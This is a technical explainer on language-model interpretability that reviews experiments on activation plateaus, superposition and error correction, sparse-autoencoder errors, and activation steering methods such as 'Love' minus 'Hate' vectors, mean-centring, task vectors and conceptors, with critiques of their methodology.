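We don't yet know what role the rings play in GPT-2, because the only published causal test used arithmetic that GPT-2 can't do. A fairer test would use a task it can probably do, such as continuing the list "Monday, Tuesday". If moving an activation around the ring changed the day GPT-2 predicted next, and an equally long move in a random plane did not, that would show that GPT-2 uses the ring's plane.

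## Measuring how the model responds when an activation is pushed

Researchers have so far found clusters, loops and directions mostly by observing activations without moving them. But this structure affects the model's output only if later layers treat some places or directions differently from others. Later layers could process two distant clusters in the same way, and two nearby activations could lie on opposite sides of a boundary where the prediction changes. To test how later layers respond, researchers move an activation and measure how the output changes.

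### Shifting one activation

1. Run the model on a short text, and store its output and the last token's activation $x$ at an early layer.
2. Choose a direction $d$ of length 1 and a size $\alpha$, and replace $x$ with $x+\alpha d$.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the new output is from the stored one.
4. Repeat for many sizes and plot the difference against $\alpha$.

If the curve stays low and then climbs steeply, the activation sits on a plateau, also called a stable region. The shape of the curve also depends on how one measures the output. A common choice is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before the shift ($p$) and after it ($q$):

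$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and never negative, so its curve has to start flat. For small shifts, halving the shift quarters the divergence. Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-shaped KL curve even when they shifted the activation just before the output matrix, where no layers were left to create a plateau. The distance between final-layer activations is a safer measure because it grows in proportion to a small shift. A plateau then appears as a shallow slope followed by a steep one.

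The path matters too. A straight line between two activations passes through shorter vectors, and its direction changes fastest in the middle. If the two activations are equally long and at right angles, the direction changes twice as fast halfway as at the ends. LayerNorm mostly passes on direction, so this alone could make the middle of the curve steeper. Turning the activation at constant length avoids the problem:

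$$x(\theta)=\cos\theta\;x+\sin\theta\,\lVert x\rVert\,u$$

Here $u$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $x$.

### Plateaus in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel tried both kinds of path on 10-token web texts, shifting the activation that enters GPT-2 small's second layer. When they turned real activations in random directions, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but they changed almost immediately when the starting points were Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. The flat start of the KL curve can't explain this difference, since it applies to both.

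Giglemiani and colleagues, working at the same layer, found that activations had a typical length of about 56. Turning an activation of that length by 40 degrees moves it by about 38, which is nearly the average distance between two real activations (40). An activation can therefore move in a random direction by almost the typical distance to another text's activation before the model's predictions change much.

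Pushing an activation towards another real activation also changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a Gaussian vector, though Heimersheim became less confident in this result after he and Lee found the flaw in the comparison. Giglemiani and colleagues' figures suggest another interpretation. The researchers pushed 1,000 activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the final-layer distance rose fastest, both in steps of length 0.5 and as a percentage of the way to the target.

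| Target | Steps of 0.5 | Percentage of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41 | 52 |
| Gaussian vector | 52 | 65 |
| Sum of dictionary entries, matched for how common they are | 50 | 57 |
| The same, also matched for angles between entries | 43 | 56 |

The output changed fastest about halfway to another real activation, where we would expect the boundary between two plateaus of similar size. A Gaussian target has no such plateau around it, so a path toward it doesn't lead into a second plateau in the same way. This would also explain why the gap nearly vanished when Lee and Heimersheim pushed along differences between unrelated vectors, since those paths didn't lead to any particular activation. The early response probably depends more on where the push leads than on whether the model is especially sensitive to its direction.

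### How large the regions are, and whether they follow meaning

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token and moved that token's activation in a straight line from $A$ to $B$. With $F$ standing for the remaining layers, they measured

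$$d(\alpha)=\lVert F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\rVert$$

When the prompt "The house at the end of the street was" ended in either "very" or "in", the distance stayed low, jumped, and then levelled off. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues took this to mean that prompts with different meanings occupy different regions, while similar prompts share one.

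The regions may follow what the model is about to write rather than what the text means. One of the dissimilar pairs ended in "call her" and "call him", which mean much the same thing, but the most likely next token was "mom" in one case and a full stop in the other. There were only six pairs, all chosen by hand, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

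The evidence about training is stronger. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper as training went on. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight. The geometry of a straight path applies to untrained models too, so it can't explain the difference between them and trained models.

Janiak and colleagues also argued that stable regions are much larger than polytopes, the small regions within which no MLP neuron switches on or off. Their paths seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions, though they would expect many neurons to switch along the way. They didn't count the switches, so this evidence is indirect. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, did count them in GPT-2 large, and found that they were denser at the boundary than elsewhere on the path.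 Many polytope boundaries may therefore bunch together at the boundary between stable regions.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026), so the earlier Gemma result may have depended on the version of Gemma or on the method.

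### How the layers build a plateau

The plateaus in GPT-2 large form gradually across the layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the activation after every layer and found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. The number of layers between the shift and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

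They then froze parts of the model by replacing a layer's outputs with their average over the whole path. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. The curves were almost the same in a version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, so the plateaus don't depend on normalisation, at least once the other layers have adapted to its removal.

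The MLPs were also most sensitive to small changes in their input near the boundary. These sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer, so small differences within layers can compound into a sharp step. For example, if each layer stretched the boundary 10 per cent more than the plateaus, 35 layers would stretch it about 28 times as much. Shinkle and Heimersheim mostly demonstrated this on single pairs of prompts, so it is uncertain how typical the details are.

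Later layers may also undo a shift. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector is injected into the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams climbs back towards 1. This would happen even if later layers corrected nothing, because the same difference makes a smaller angle as the stream's norm grows.

The same paper shows that the difference between the two streams also shrinks along the injected direction. This is better evidence, because the difference would stay the same if later layers only added their usual outputs.

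### Does superposition require error correction?

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of an argument about superposition. In superposition, feature directions overlap, so inactive features get small false readings. If each layer computed with these readings and wrote the results back to the residual stream, errors would accumulate from layer to layer. A model could prevent this by suppressing weak readings, for example with neurons that respond only above a threshold.

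Thresholds would produce plateaus. In 768 dimensions, a random push is nearly at right angles to any given feature direction. Even among 24,576 randomly placed feature directions, the one best aligned with the push would have a cosine of only about 0.145 with it. If a push of length 1 along a feature's direction just crosses its threshold, a random push would have to be about seven times as long to cross any of them.

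Lawrence Chan objected, in a comment on the report, that superposition isn't needed to explain these results. Similar texts have slightly different activations but usually the same correct continuation, so a model that predicts well has to be insensitive to small changes around real activations. Training doesn't require the same insensitivity around Gaussian vectors, which never occur as activations. A random push in a high-dimensional space also has little effect along the few directions that later layers use.

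Heimersheim agreed that the plateaus don't distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that Chan's account doesn't explain what makes the model insensitive. That is true, although the MLPs could produce the insensitivity with thresholds that have nothing to do with interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also raise the possibility that real activations lie on a manifold and that later layers move stray activations back onto it.

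Giglemiani and colleagues' experiments count against the simplest version of the error-correction explanation. If a plateau forms around any sum of a few features, one should also form around a sum of a few sparse autoencoder entries. They tested such sums in the experiment where real activations could be pushed further than Gaussian vectors. Sums of entries with realistic angles could be pushed about as far as Gaussian vectors, and sums that matched real activations only in how common their entries were could be pushed the least. Either the entries aren't the features whose sums have plateaus, or it also matters which features occur together.

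Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a more specific test. To suppress interference but keep real signals, a model should respond more readily to a push along one feature than to an equally long push split between two. They turned activations towards mixtures of two directions and recorded how far they could go before the response crossed a threshold. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts pushed along each direction, and $a_1$ and $b_1$ the amounts needed when pushing along only one. They fitted the curve

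$$\left(\frac{a}{a_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{b}{b_1}\right)^p=1$$

At $p=2$ the curve is an ellipse, and splitting the push between directions makes no difference after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. Such a response can't favour more directions than there are dimensions, but superposition would require it to. Above 2 the curve bulges outwards, so a push that mixes directions has to be longer to have the same effect.

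In Gemma-2-9B, the median exponent was 2.30 for directions between contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.02 for differences between unrelated activations. The exponent for contrasting prompts was above 2 in all six models, and fell towards 2 as the directions were rotated away from the originals.

The effect is small. When both directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long as a push along one of them, which is about 5 per cent longer at $p=2.3$. The true effect may be larger if the directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

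Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that preliminary searches for directions with a high exponent found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Their results are good evidence that these models treat certain directions differently from mixtures of them. It is still unclear whether the purpose of this difference in treatment is to suppress interference.

### Pushing along autoencoder errors and entries

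The same experiment can test a sparse autoencoder, because the rebuilt activation is the original plus an error. These errors disturbed GPT-2 much more than random changes of equal length, but matching the covariance as well removed most of the difference. Matching only the length is a weak control because a random direction lies mostly in dimensions where activations hardly vary, and later layers are probably not very sensitive to changes there.

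Autoencoder errors are also largely predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its norm. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. Because the error depends so much on the activation, it is likely to lie in directions the model uses.

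At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors of ordinary autoencoders to various lengths, and the model's response curves stayed close to those for covariance-matched directions. The errors still raise GPT-2's loss, but they aren't unusually harmful compared with other changes that resemble real variation in the activations.

Pushing along individual dictionary entries has given mixed results. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey removed or doubled active entries in a four-layer model and compared the effects with those of other changes of the same size. He concluded that the entries were unusually influential. In GPT-2 small, all the entries that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than uniformly random directions, but whether they had more effect than covariance-matched directions depended on the autoencoder. Entries from autoencoders that used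 fewer entries per activation had more effect. Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions did no better than ordinary ones, although one would expect them to find the directions that matter most for prediction.

*Finding features in Transformers* (2026) repeated the comparison in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. Pushing along dictionary entries mostly had the same effect as pushing along differences between random activations, while pushing along a direction from English to Mandarin left the plateau after a much smaller turn. The destination could again be part of the reason, because this push moves an English activation towards real Mandarin ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured a median exponent of 2.19 for the most active entries in Gemma, so the model may treat entries slightly differently from their mixtures even if a push along one isn't especially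 disruptive.

### Circles through an activation

The most detailed study of how later layers treat real and made-up activations is by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, but not GPT-2. They turned an activation all the way round a circle centred on zero and ran every point through a block of one or more layers $f$:

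$$\gamma(\theta)=\lVert x\rVert(\hat{x}\cos\theta+u\sin\theta),\qquad \eta(\theta)=f(\gamma(\theta))$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is $x$ scaled to length 1. The output $\eta$ is also a closed loop, but a distorted one, and they measured the distortion in two ways:

- Growth, $\lVert\eta(\theta)\rVert/\lVert\gamma(\theta)\rVert$, is how much longer the block makes the vector at each point.
- Stretching, $\lVert d\eta/d\theta\rVert$, is how far the output moves for a small turn of the input. Where it is low, the block keeps neighbouring points close together compared with the rest of the circle.

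Some tests isolated the MLPs by removing all the context except the token that marks the beginning of the text. That token was kept because without it the remaining activation can take on the enormous length of an attention sink. The growth curves were similar with the full context.

Natural activations were compared with three synthetic kinds: random directions with similar lengths, vectors with shuffled coordinates, and Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. Natural activations sat in a wide region of modest growth surrounded by much higher growth, often on a small peak within the region. Shuffled and Gaussian vectors also fell inside the region, but they had little or no peak, and at many layers they got shorter. The random directions fell outside it.

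Getting shorter is a strange thing for an activation to do. If a block adds $\delta$ to $x$, the squared length changes by $2x\cdot\delta+\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so the activation shrinks only if

$$\cos(x,\delta)<-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{2\lVert x\rVert}$$

If $\delta$ is a fifth as long as $x$, the cosine between them has to be below −0.1. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, that is more than six standard deviations below the mean for a random $\delta$, so the layers must be systematically writing updates that point partly opposite to these vectors.

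Growth alone was enough to tell natural activations from Gaussian ones at many layers. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation grows more than a randomly chosen Gaussian one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | Layer 26 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.897 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.869 | 0.555 |
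| OLMo 3 7B | 0.618 | 0.890 | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.935 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.965 | 0.836 |

The headline scores of 0.965 to 0.997 come from each model's best layer. At Qwen's layer 36, the score was 0.478.

Differences in length might explain part of the separation. Gaussian vectors match the average squared length of natural activations, but a few tokens with enormous activations can inflate that average and make the Gaussian vectors longer than most natural activations. The same addition would then lengthen them by a smaller fraction, but this can't explain why they shrink. As synthetic vectors passed through more layers, their growth approached that of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the vectors towards more natural regions.

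Around a single activation, stretching was low for both natural and synthetic vectors. The two kinds differed when a circle was drawn through a pair of vectors and passed through several layers. Between two natural activations there was usually a barrier, a section of the circle that the layers pulled apart. Pairs of synthetic vectors generally shared one low-stretch region with no barrier. On fresh samples of 128 pairs, barrier height distinguished natural from Gaussian pairs with scores of 0.963 in Llama, 0.984 in OLMo and 0.938 in Qwen.

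Finlayson and colleagues call the low-stretch regions attracting basins. Stretching there is low relative to the rest of the circle, which doesn't by itself show that nearby activations end up closer together. The basins do seem related to the kind of text. Llama's activations from English, Chinese and Greek articles fell into three separate basins, and the English one was the largest.

The barriers are close relatives of the jumps that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 small, and both results set real activations apart from Gaussian vectors with the same offset, principal components and correlations. The mean and covariance therefore don't capture all the structure these models use. A likely reason is that a Gaussian vector is a blend. Given $N$ real activations $x_k$ with mean $m$, we can produce one by drawing a standard normal number $g_k$ for each activation and computing

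$$m+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k\,(x_k-m)$$

Each Gaussian vector contains a little of every text in the sample, while a real activation comes from one text with one set of likely continuations. Keeping the activations of two texts apart helps later layers predict how each text continues, but there is much less for those layers to separate between two Gaussian vectors.

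## Making a steering vector and testing it

A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its text in an intended way, for example to make it kinder or to turn a sports story into a fantasy. Adding an arbitrary vector doesn't change the text usefully. One way to find a suitable vector that takes little compute is to run the model on text that already has the desired property and save its activations.

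### "Love" minus "Hate"

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, did this with single pairs of prompts, mostly in GPT-2 XL. They call the method activation addition. For their best-known vector, the steps are:

1. Run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", and save the activations that enter layer 6. If one prompt is shorter, pad it with spaces.
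2. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, token by token.
3. Multiply the difference by a steering strength, here 5.
4. Run the model on a new prompt as far as layer 6, add the result to the activations of the first tokens, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Without the vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Vectors made from other pairs of prompts led the model to produce insults, conspiracy theories, and a claim that people go to the Vatican to see the Eiffel Tower.

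These examples show what the method can do, but not how often it works. Turner and colleagues tried various pairs, generated three continuations for each example and printed the most striking. Some vectors failed, including one meant to make the model shout a phrase after the word "goose". The Eiffel Tower and anger vectors failed in Llama-1-13B.

A steering vector can be much longer than the activations it is added to. At layer 20, "Anger" minus "Calm" with a strength of 10 was nearly ten times as long. Adding a vector that long at right angles to an activation would turn the activation by 84 degrees. The text probably stays coherent partly because the vector is added at so few tokens. "Anger" and "Calm" take two tokens each, so in "I think you're" the vector is added only to the activations of "I" and "think", and the later tokens enter layer 20 with their usual activations.

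Adding random vectors of the same length as the anger vector at strength 10 noticeably changed GPT-2 XL's output but left it about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector did, so its effect on tone doesn't come from disturbing the model more.

The layers before layer 20 contribute much of what makes the vector effective, so the vector does more than insert an extra word. When Turner and colleagues added the difference between the token embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20, the text became hardly any angrier. Activations from just before layer 2 worked better, and those from layer 20 worked best.

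### How they measured side effects

For a more systematic test, Turner and colleagues made a vector from "weddings" minus a space and added it at layer 16 with a strength of 1. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "honeymoon", and measured the model's perplexity on their sentences. They also tried putting "weddings" in front of each sentence in place of adding the vector. The table gives perplexity divided by that of the unmodified model, so values below 1 mean better prediction.

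| Sentences | Steering vector | "weddings" in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Both methods helped with wedding sentences, but only the extra word hurt other sentences. The word is a crude prompt, though, and a proper instruction to talk about weddings might hurt them less.

The vector also changed the probabilities of the right words. On average over 500 documents, the probability of "bride" rose about fivefold, while the largest drop for any token was about 30 per cent. On nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences, such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", the vector hardly changed how often the correct word was among the model's top guesses.

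This is good evidence that a mild vector can be specific. But these tests measure how well the model predicts text that people wrote, and they use a strength of 1, whereas many of the striking examples used 5 to 15. Stronger steering can make the model's own text worse. When Turner and colleagues used the love vector to make Llama-3-8B continue negative film reviews positively, the success rate rose from 42 to 67 per cent, but the perplexity of the continuations, measured with a GPT-3 model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2. Some increase is unavoidable, because praise is an unlikely continuation of a bad review.

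### Why subtract anything?

"Love" on its own worked badly. At layer 10 with a strength of 3, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with remarks like "You are the worst person I've ever met". ojorgensen suggested that subtracting "Hate" helps for two reasons. Write $b$ for the offset and $f$ for a feature:

$$x_{\text{love}} - x_{\text{hate}} = (b + f_{\text{love}}) - (b + f_{\text{hate}}) = f_{\text{love}} - f_{\text{hate}}$$

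Subtracting the activations for "hate" from those for "love" cancels the offset they share. If love and hate aren't exact opposites in activation space, the resulting vector also combines two features, adding love and removing hate. Subtracting the activations for any second prompt would cancel the offset, which may be why a single space was enough as the second prompt for the wedding vector.

Many properties have no obvious opposite. What would one subtract from fantasy? Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, therefore remove the offset directly. They collect a target dataset whose texts share the desired property, and write each of its activations as

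$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the feature and $v_i$ is everything else about that token and its context. Averaging over $n$ activations gives

$$\mu_{\text{target}} = \bar{\alpha} f + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \;\to\; \bar{\alpha} f + b$$

The last term vanishes as $n$ grows if the $v_i$ are independent and average zero. The average over ordinary text is approximately $b$, so

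$$\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}} \approx \bar{\alpha} f$$

This is mean-centring, and it can matter a lot. In the earlier example, the activation has a squared length of 10,000, of which the offset accounts for 6,000. If the feature has a length of 15, the uncentred average of the target dataset is about 79 long, and its cosine with the feature is only 0.19.

We now add five times each vector to an ordinary activation that lacks the feature. The parts are at right angles, so their shares of the length don't add up to 100 per cent.

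| | Offset | Feature | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 77% | 0% | 63% |
| Uncentred vector added | 98% | 16% | 13% |
| Centred vector added | 62% | 60% | 51% |

LayerNorm mainly passes on these proportions. The uncentred vector therefore adds so much extra offset that it obscures most of what the prompt contributed, while the centred one preserves most of it and adds nearly four times as much of the feature. Consistent with this, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) found that steering newer models by addition often produced repetitive, incoherent text, and suggests that uncentred averages are especially disruptive.

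Averaging over more activations brings the steering vector closer to the feature's direction. In the same example, a single centred activation would have a cosine of only about 0.23 with the feature, because the rest of its content is much longer than the feature's component, which has length 15. An average over 200 independent activations would have a cosine of 0.96. A single pair of prompts can still work if the two are very similar, because subtracting their activations cancels whatever they share.

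Pairing has no other effect on the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, so shuffling the pairs would give the same vector. That study and others have tested how reliably such vectors work.

### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

The logit lens is a way to get an idea of what a vector $v$ contains before steering with it. One multiplies $v$ by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row $e_t$ for each token, and lists the tokens with the highest values of $e_t \cdot v$. These are the tokens whose scores $v$ would raise most if it went straight to the output.

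The list of top tokens is only a rough guide, because later layers can transform the vector before it reaches the output. Some token will also always rank first, even by chance. Among 50,257 random directions in the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, the best match to any vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The list is therefore evidence only if the top tokens have something in common that one would expect from the dataset.

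Jorgensen and colleagues applied this to stories that GPT-3.5 wrote, 200 in each of three genres. They averaged the activations at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL and listed each genre's top five tokens, some of which are word fragments.

| Genre | Uncentred average | Centred average |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce |
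| Science fiction | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar |
| Sports | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

An uncentred vector gives each token the score $e_t\cdot b + e_t\cdot f$, where $b$ is the offset and $f$ is the feature. If the offset is several times longer than the feature, the ranking depends mostly on $e_t\cdot b$, which is the same for every genre. At layer 1, where GPT-2 XL's offset is still small, the uncentred lists do differ. The fantasy list includes "maiden" and "magical", though most of its other words have no clear connection to the genre. One could test this explanation directly by reading the average activation for ordinary text in the same way. If the offset is responsible, that list should also start with words like "unthinkable"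 and "enormous".

The centred sports words are mostly about drama and victory, which fits sports stories better than sports in general. Jorgensen handled this by subtracting the average over stories of all three genres instead of the average over ordinary text. The top words became "applause", "clinch", "cheering", "cheers" and "spectators", followed by others such as "scoreboard", "Wembley" and "referee".

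The idea is that the sports average contains $b + f_{\text{stories}} + f_{\text{sports}}$, and the average over stories contains $b + f_{\text{stories}}$. With only three genres, however, the average over stories also contains a third of each genre's own feature. What remains after subtracting is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} f_{\text{sports}} - \tfrac{1}{3} f_{\text{fantasy}} - \tfrac{1}{3} f_{\text{sci-fi}}$$

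The tokens at the bottom of the list fit this. They include "habitable", "sentient", "interstellar" and "planetary", so the vector points away from science fiction as well as towards sports. If the average covered twenty genres, each genre other than sports would contribute only a twentieth of its feature.

Subtracting stories also has an advantage that Jorgensen doesn't mention. GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories, so subtracting them should remove whatever is typical of its prose. Subtracting web pages leaves that in the vector.

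### Does centring improve steering?

Jorgensen and colleagues first tested mean-centring on toxic text. GPT-2 small continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments, and two other models scored how toxic and how positive the continuations were. One target dataset was 500 loving paragraphs written by GPT-3.5, and the other was real comments that scored zero for every kind of toxicity. They compared mean-centring with an uncentred loving vector, a "Love" minus "Hate" vector, and no steering.

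The centred loving vector gave the lowest toxicity and the most positive text. The vector from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, but it did not make the text much more positive. It seems that the choice of dataset can control such side effects.

But neither score measures whether the text makes sense. One continuation steered with the loving vector includes "She loved everything. She loved herself," and another repeats "forever" several times in a few lines. The unsteered continuations in the paper's appendix are more toxic but usually more coherent.

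The comparison with the uncentred vector also may not have controlled for length. Jorgensen and colleagues chose strengths by minimising toxicity, but list only one strength for loving text, 65. If they used 65 for both vectors, the uncentred one probably moved the activations much further, because it also contains the offset. In the worked example, it would be about five times as long. Comparing the vectors at equal lengths would show how much of the difference in results comes from direction.

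In the genre test, GPT-2 small received the first half of a story and wrote 80 more tokens while the vector for a different genre was added at layer 3 with a strength of 60. The continuations were scored by how often they used word stems that appeared at least twice in one genre's stories and never in the other two. In all three pairings, words from the target genre became more common and words from the original genre less common. In one continuation, a sorcerer exploring a cave "picked up his lightsaber and attempted to kill it".

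A vector can improve this score just by making the model use words that are common in the target dataset. In the appendix, the model continues five science-fiction stories under the sports vector, and none of the continuations mentions a sport. They are about battles, swords and strong emotions, which is roughly what one would expect from the centred sports words. A vector with stories subtracted might have done better.

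### Task vectors

The best evidence for centring comes from tasks with right answers. In 2023 Todd and colleagues showed that adding a vector can make a model carry out a task without instructions or examples. Their simplest version works as follows:

1. Write prompts that demonstrate the task, such as "hot:cold, old:" for antonyms.
2. Average the final token's activation over many such prompts.
3. Add this average to the activation of a bare prompt. With a vector for capital cities, "England:" should produce "London".

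Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average activation over ordinary text from these vectors and tested the results on six tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 15, average accuracy rose from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from naming capital cities and translating English into French. The gains on antonyms, capital letters, past tenses and plurals were small.

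Postmus and Abreu (2024) repeated the comparison in the same model in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. They tuned the steering strength at every layer and reported the best accuracy, averaged over five runs. They also tested conceptors, which multiply the activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector. The matrix preserves directions in which the task's activations are typically large and shrinks the others.

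| Task | Addition | Centred addition | Conceptor | Centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capital letters | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Capital cities | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Centring improved steering by addition on every task. The strength was tuned for both centred and uncentred vectors, so the gain isn't just due to length. The gain was small for capital letters, which is unsurprising because accuracy was already 93 per cent without centring. But conceptors without centring did better than addition with it, so the offset that centring removes isn't the only thing that limits addition.

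Jorgensen and colleagues also found that centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J, and that layers with higher average cosines did not benefit more. One might expect those layers to benefit more if the offset is what makes an uncentred vector less effective.

The explanation could still be right. Average cosine measures how long the offset is relative to whole activations, while the damage depends on how long it is relative to the feature, and that ratio could also change from layer to layer. A late layer may also have too few layers after it for any task vector to work. Measuring the lengths of the centred vector and the offset at each layer would be a better test. So would comparing models, since Jorgensen and colleagues found much less anisotropy in Llama-2 than in GPT-J, but for Llama-2 they give only an example of generated text.

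Centring seems to help in newer models too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) worked with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured a target relative to the average of many classes of text instead of a single neutral class, and report that this change alone improved steering.

### Using the vector to recognise text

If a vector really represents fantasy, it should also recognise fantasy stories. Jorgensen tested this with a simple classifier:

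1. Average the activations of some of the fantasy stories, and subtract the average over ordinary text to get $v$.
2. For each new text, compute the dot product $g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the text's activation.
3. Label the text as fantasy if the dot product exceeds a threshold.

The new texts were other fantasy stories, science-fiction and sports stories, and ordinary web text. Jorgensen scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fantasy story gets a higher dot product than a randomly chosen text of another kind, which would be 0.5 by chance. The best AUC in GPT-2 small was close to 0.95, using the output of the tenth attention layer.

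To score 0.95, the vector must separate the genres well, as well as telling GPT-3.5's stories from ordinary web text, which is easy. If the three other kinds of text were equally common, a vector that only told these stories from web text would score 1 against web text and 0.5 against each of the other two genres, or about 0.67 overall. As with the genre clusters, vocabulary alone might be enough to separate the genres.

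The score of 0.95 is also slightly too high, because it is the best from about 36 places in the model, picked after seeing the scores. It measures how well fantasy can be recognised, which is different from producing it. The best score came from an attention layer's output, while the steering experiments added their vectors to the residual stream.

Jorgensen was right to test on new stories, because almost any vector seems to work on the examples that produced it. A linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 20 activations in 768 dimensions, because it has far more weights to adjust than labels to match.

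Subtracting averages has the same problem, even though it doesn't search for a good fit. Suppose the 20 activations are pure noise of length $s$, with ten labelled "yes" and ten "no" at random. Each "yes" example makes up a tenth of the "yes" average, so its dot product with the difference vector includes $s^2/10$ from itself. The other 19 examples add random terms that typically total about $0.016\,s^2$ in size. The "yes" examples therefore score around $0.1\,s^2$ and the "no" examples around $-0.1\,s^2$, and the two groups almost never overlap. On new examples, the same vector does no better than chance.

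Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, so the false separation is less extreme. But a plot that neatly separates twenty prompts into two groups is still no evidence that a vector means anything. Holding out some texts is also not enough if they are near copies of the others, as stories generated from a single GPT-3.5 prompt may be.

### Position, layer and ordinary text

The same dataset can give different results depending on which token the vector is added to. The examples in ojorgensen's post add it to the first token, with strengths of 60 to 180, while Jorgensen and colleagues always add it to the last token. Strengths for the two positions aren't comparable, because the first token's activation can be many times longer than the other tokens' activations.

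Turner and colleagues found that adding a vector at later tokens had a stronger effect, but that changing the last token reliably broke the syntax. This seems to conflict with the choice of Jorgensen and colleagues. One possible reason is that the activation for a single prompt such as "weddings" includes the model's prediction of the word that comes after "weddings". That prediction competes with the correct next word when the activation is added to the last token. An average over thousands of tokens doesn't favour any particular next word as strongly.

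The best layer for adding a steering vector depends on the property. Turner and colleagues found that the wedding vector had the strongest effect at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. More than 90 per cent of continuations mentioned weddings with the vector added there, compared with about 2 per cent without it, and adding it at later layers had less effect. A "love" vector also worked best at layer 6, but a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. In GPT-J, Postmus and Abreu found that task vectors worked best between layers 9 and 16.

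It is also not obvious what counts as ordinary text. Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 web pages of under 500 tokens each, from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and averaged over every token. Leaving the first token out of both averages would be safer, because otherwise a difference in length between the stories and the web pages would affect the vector.

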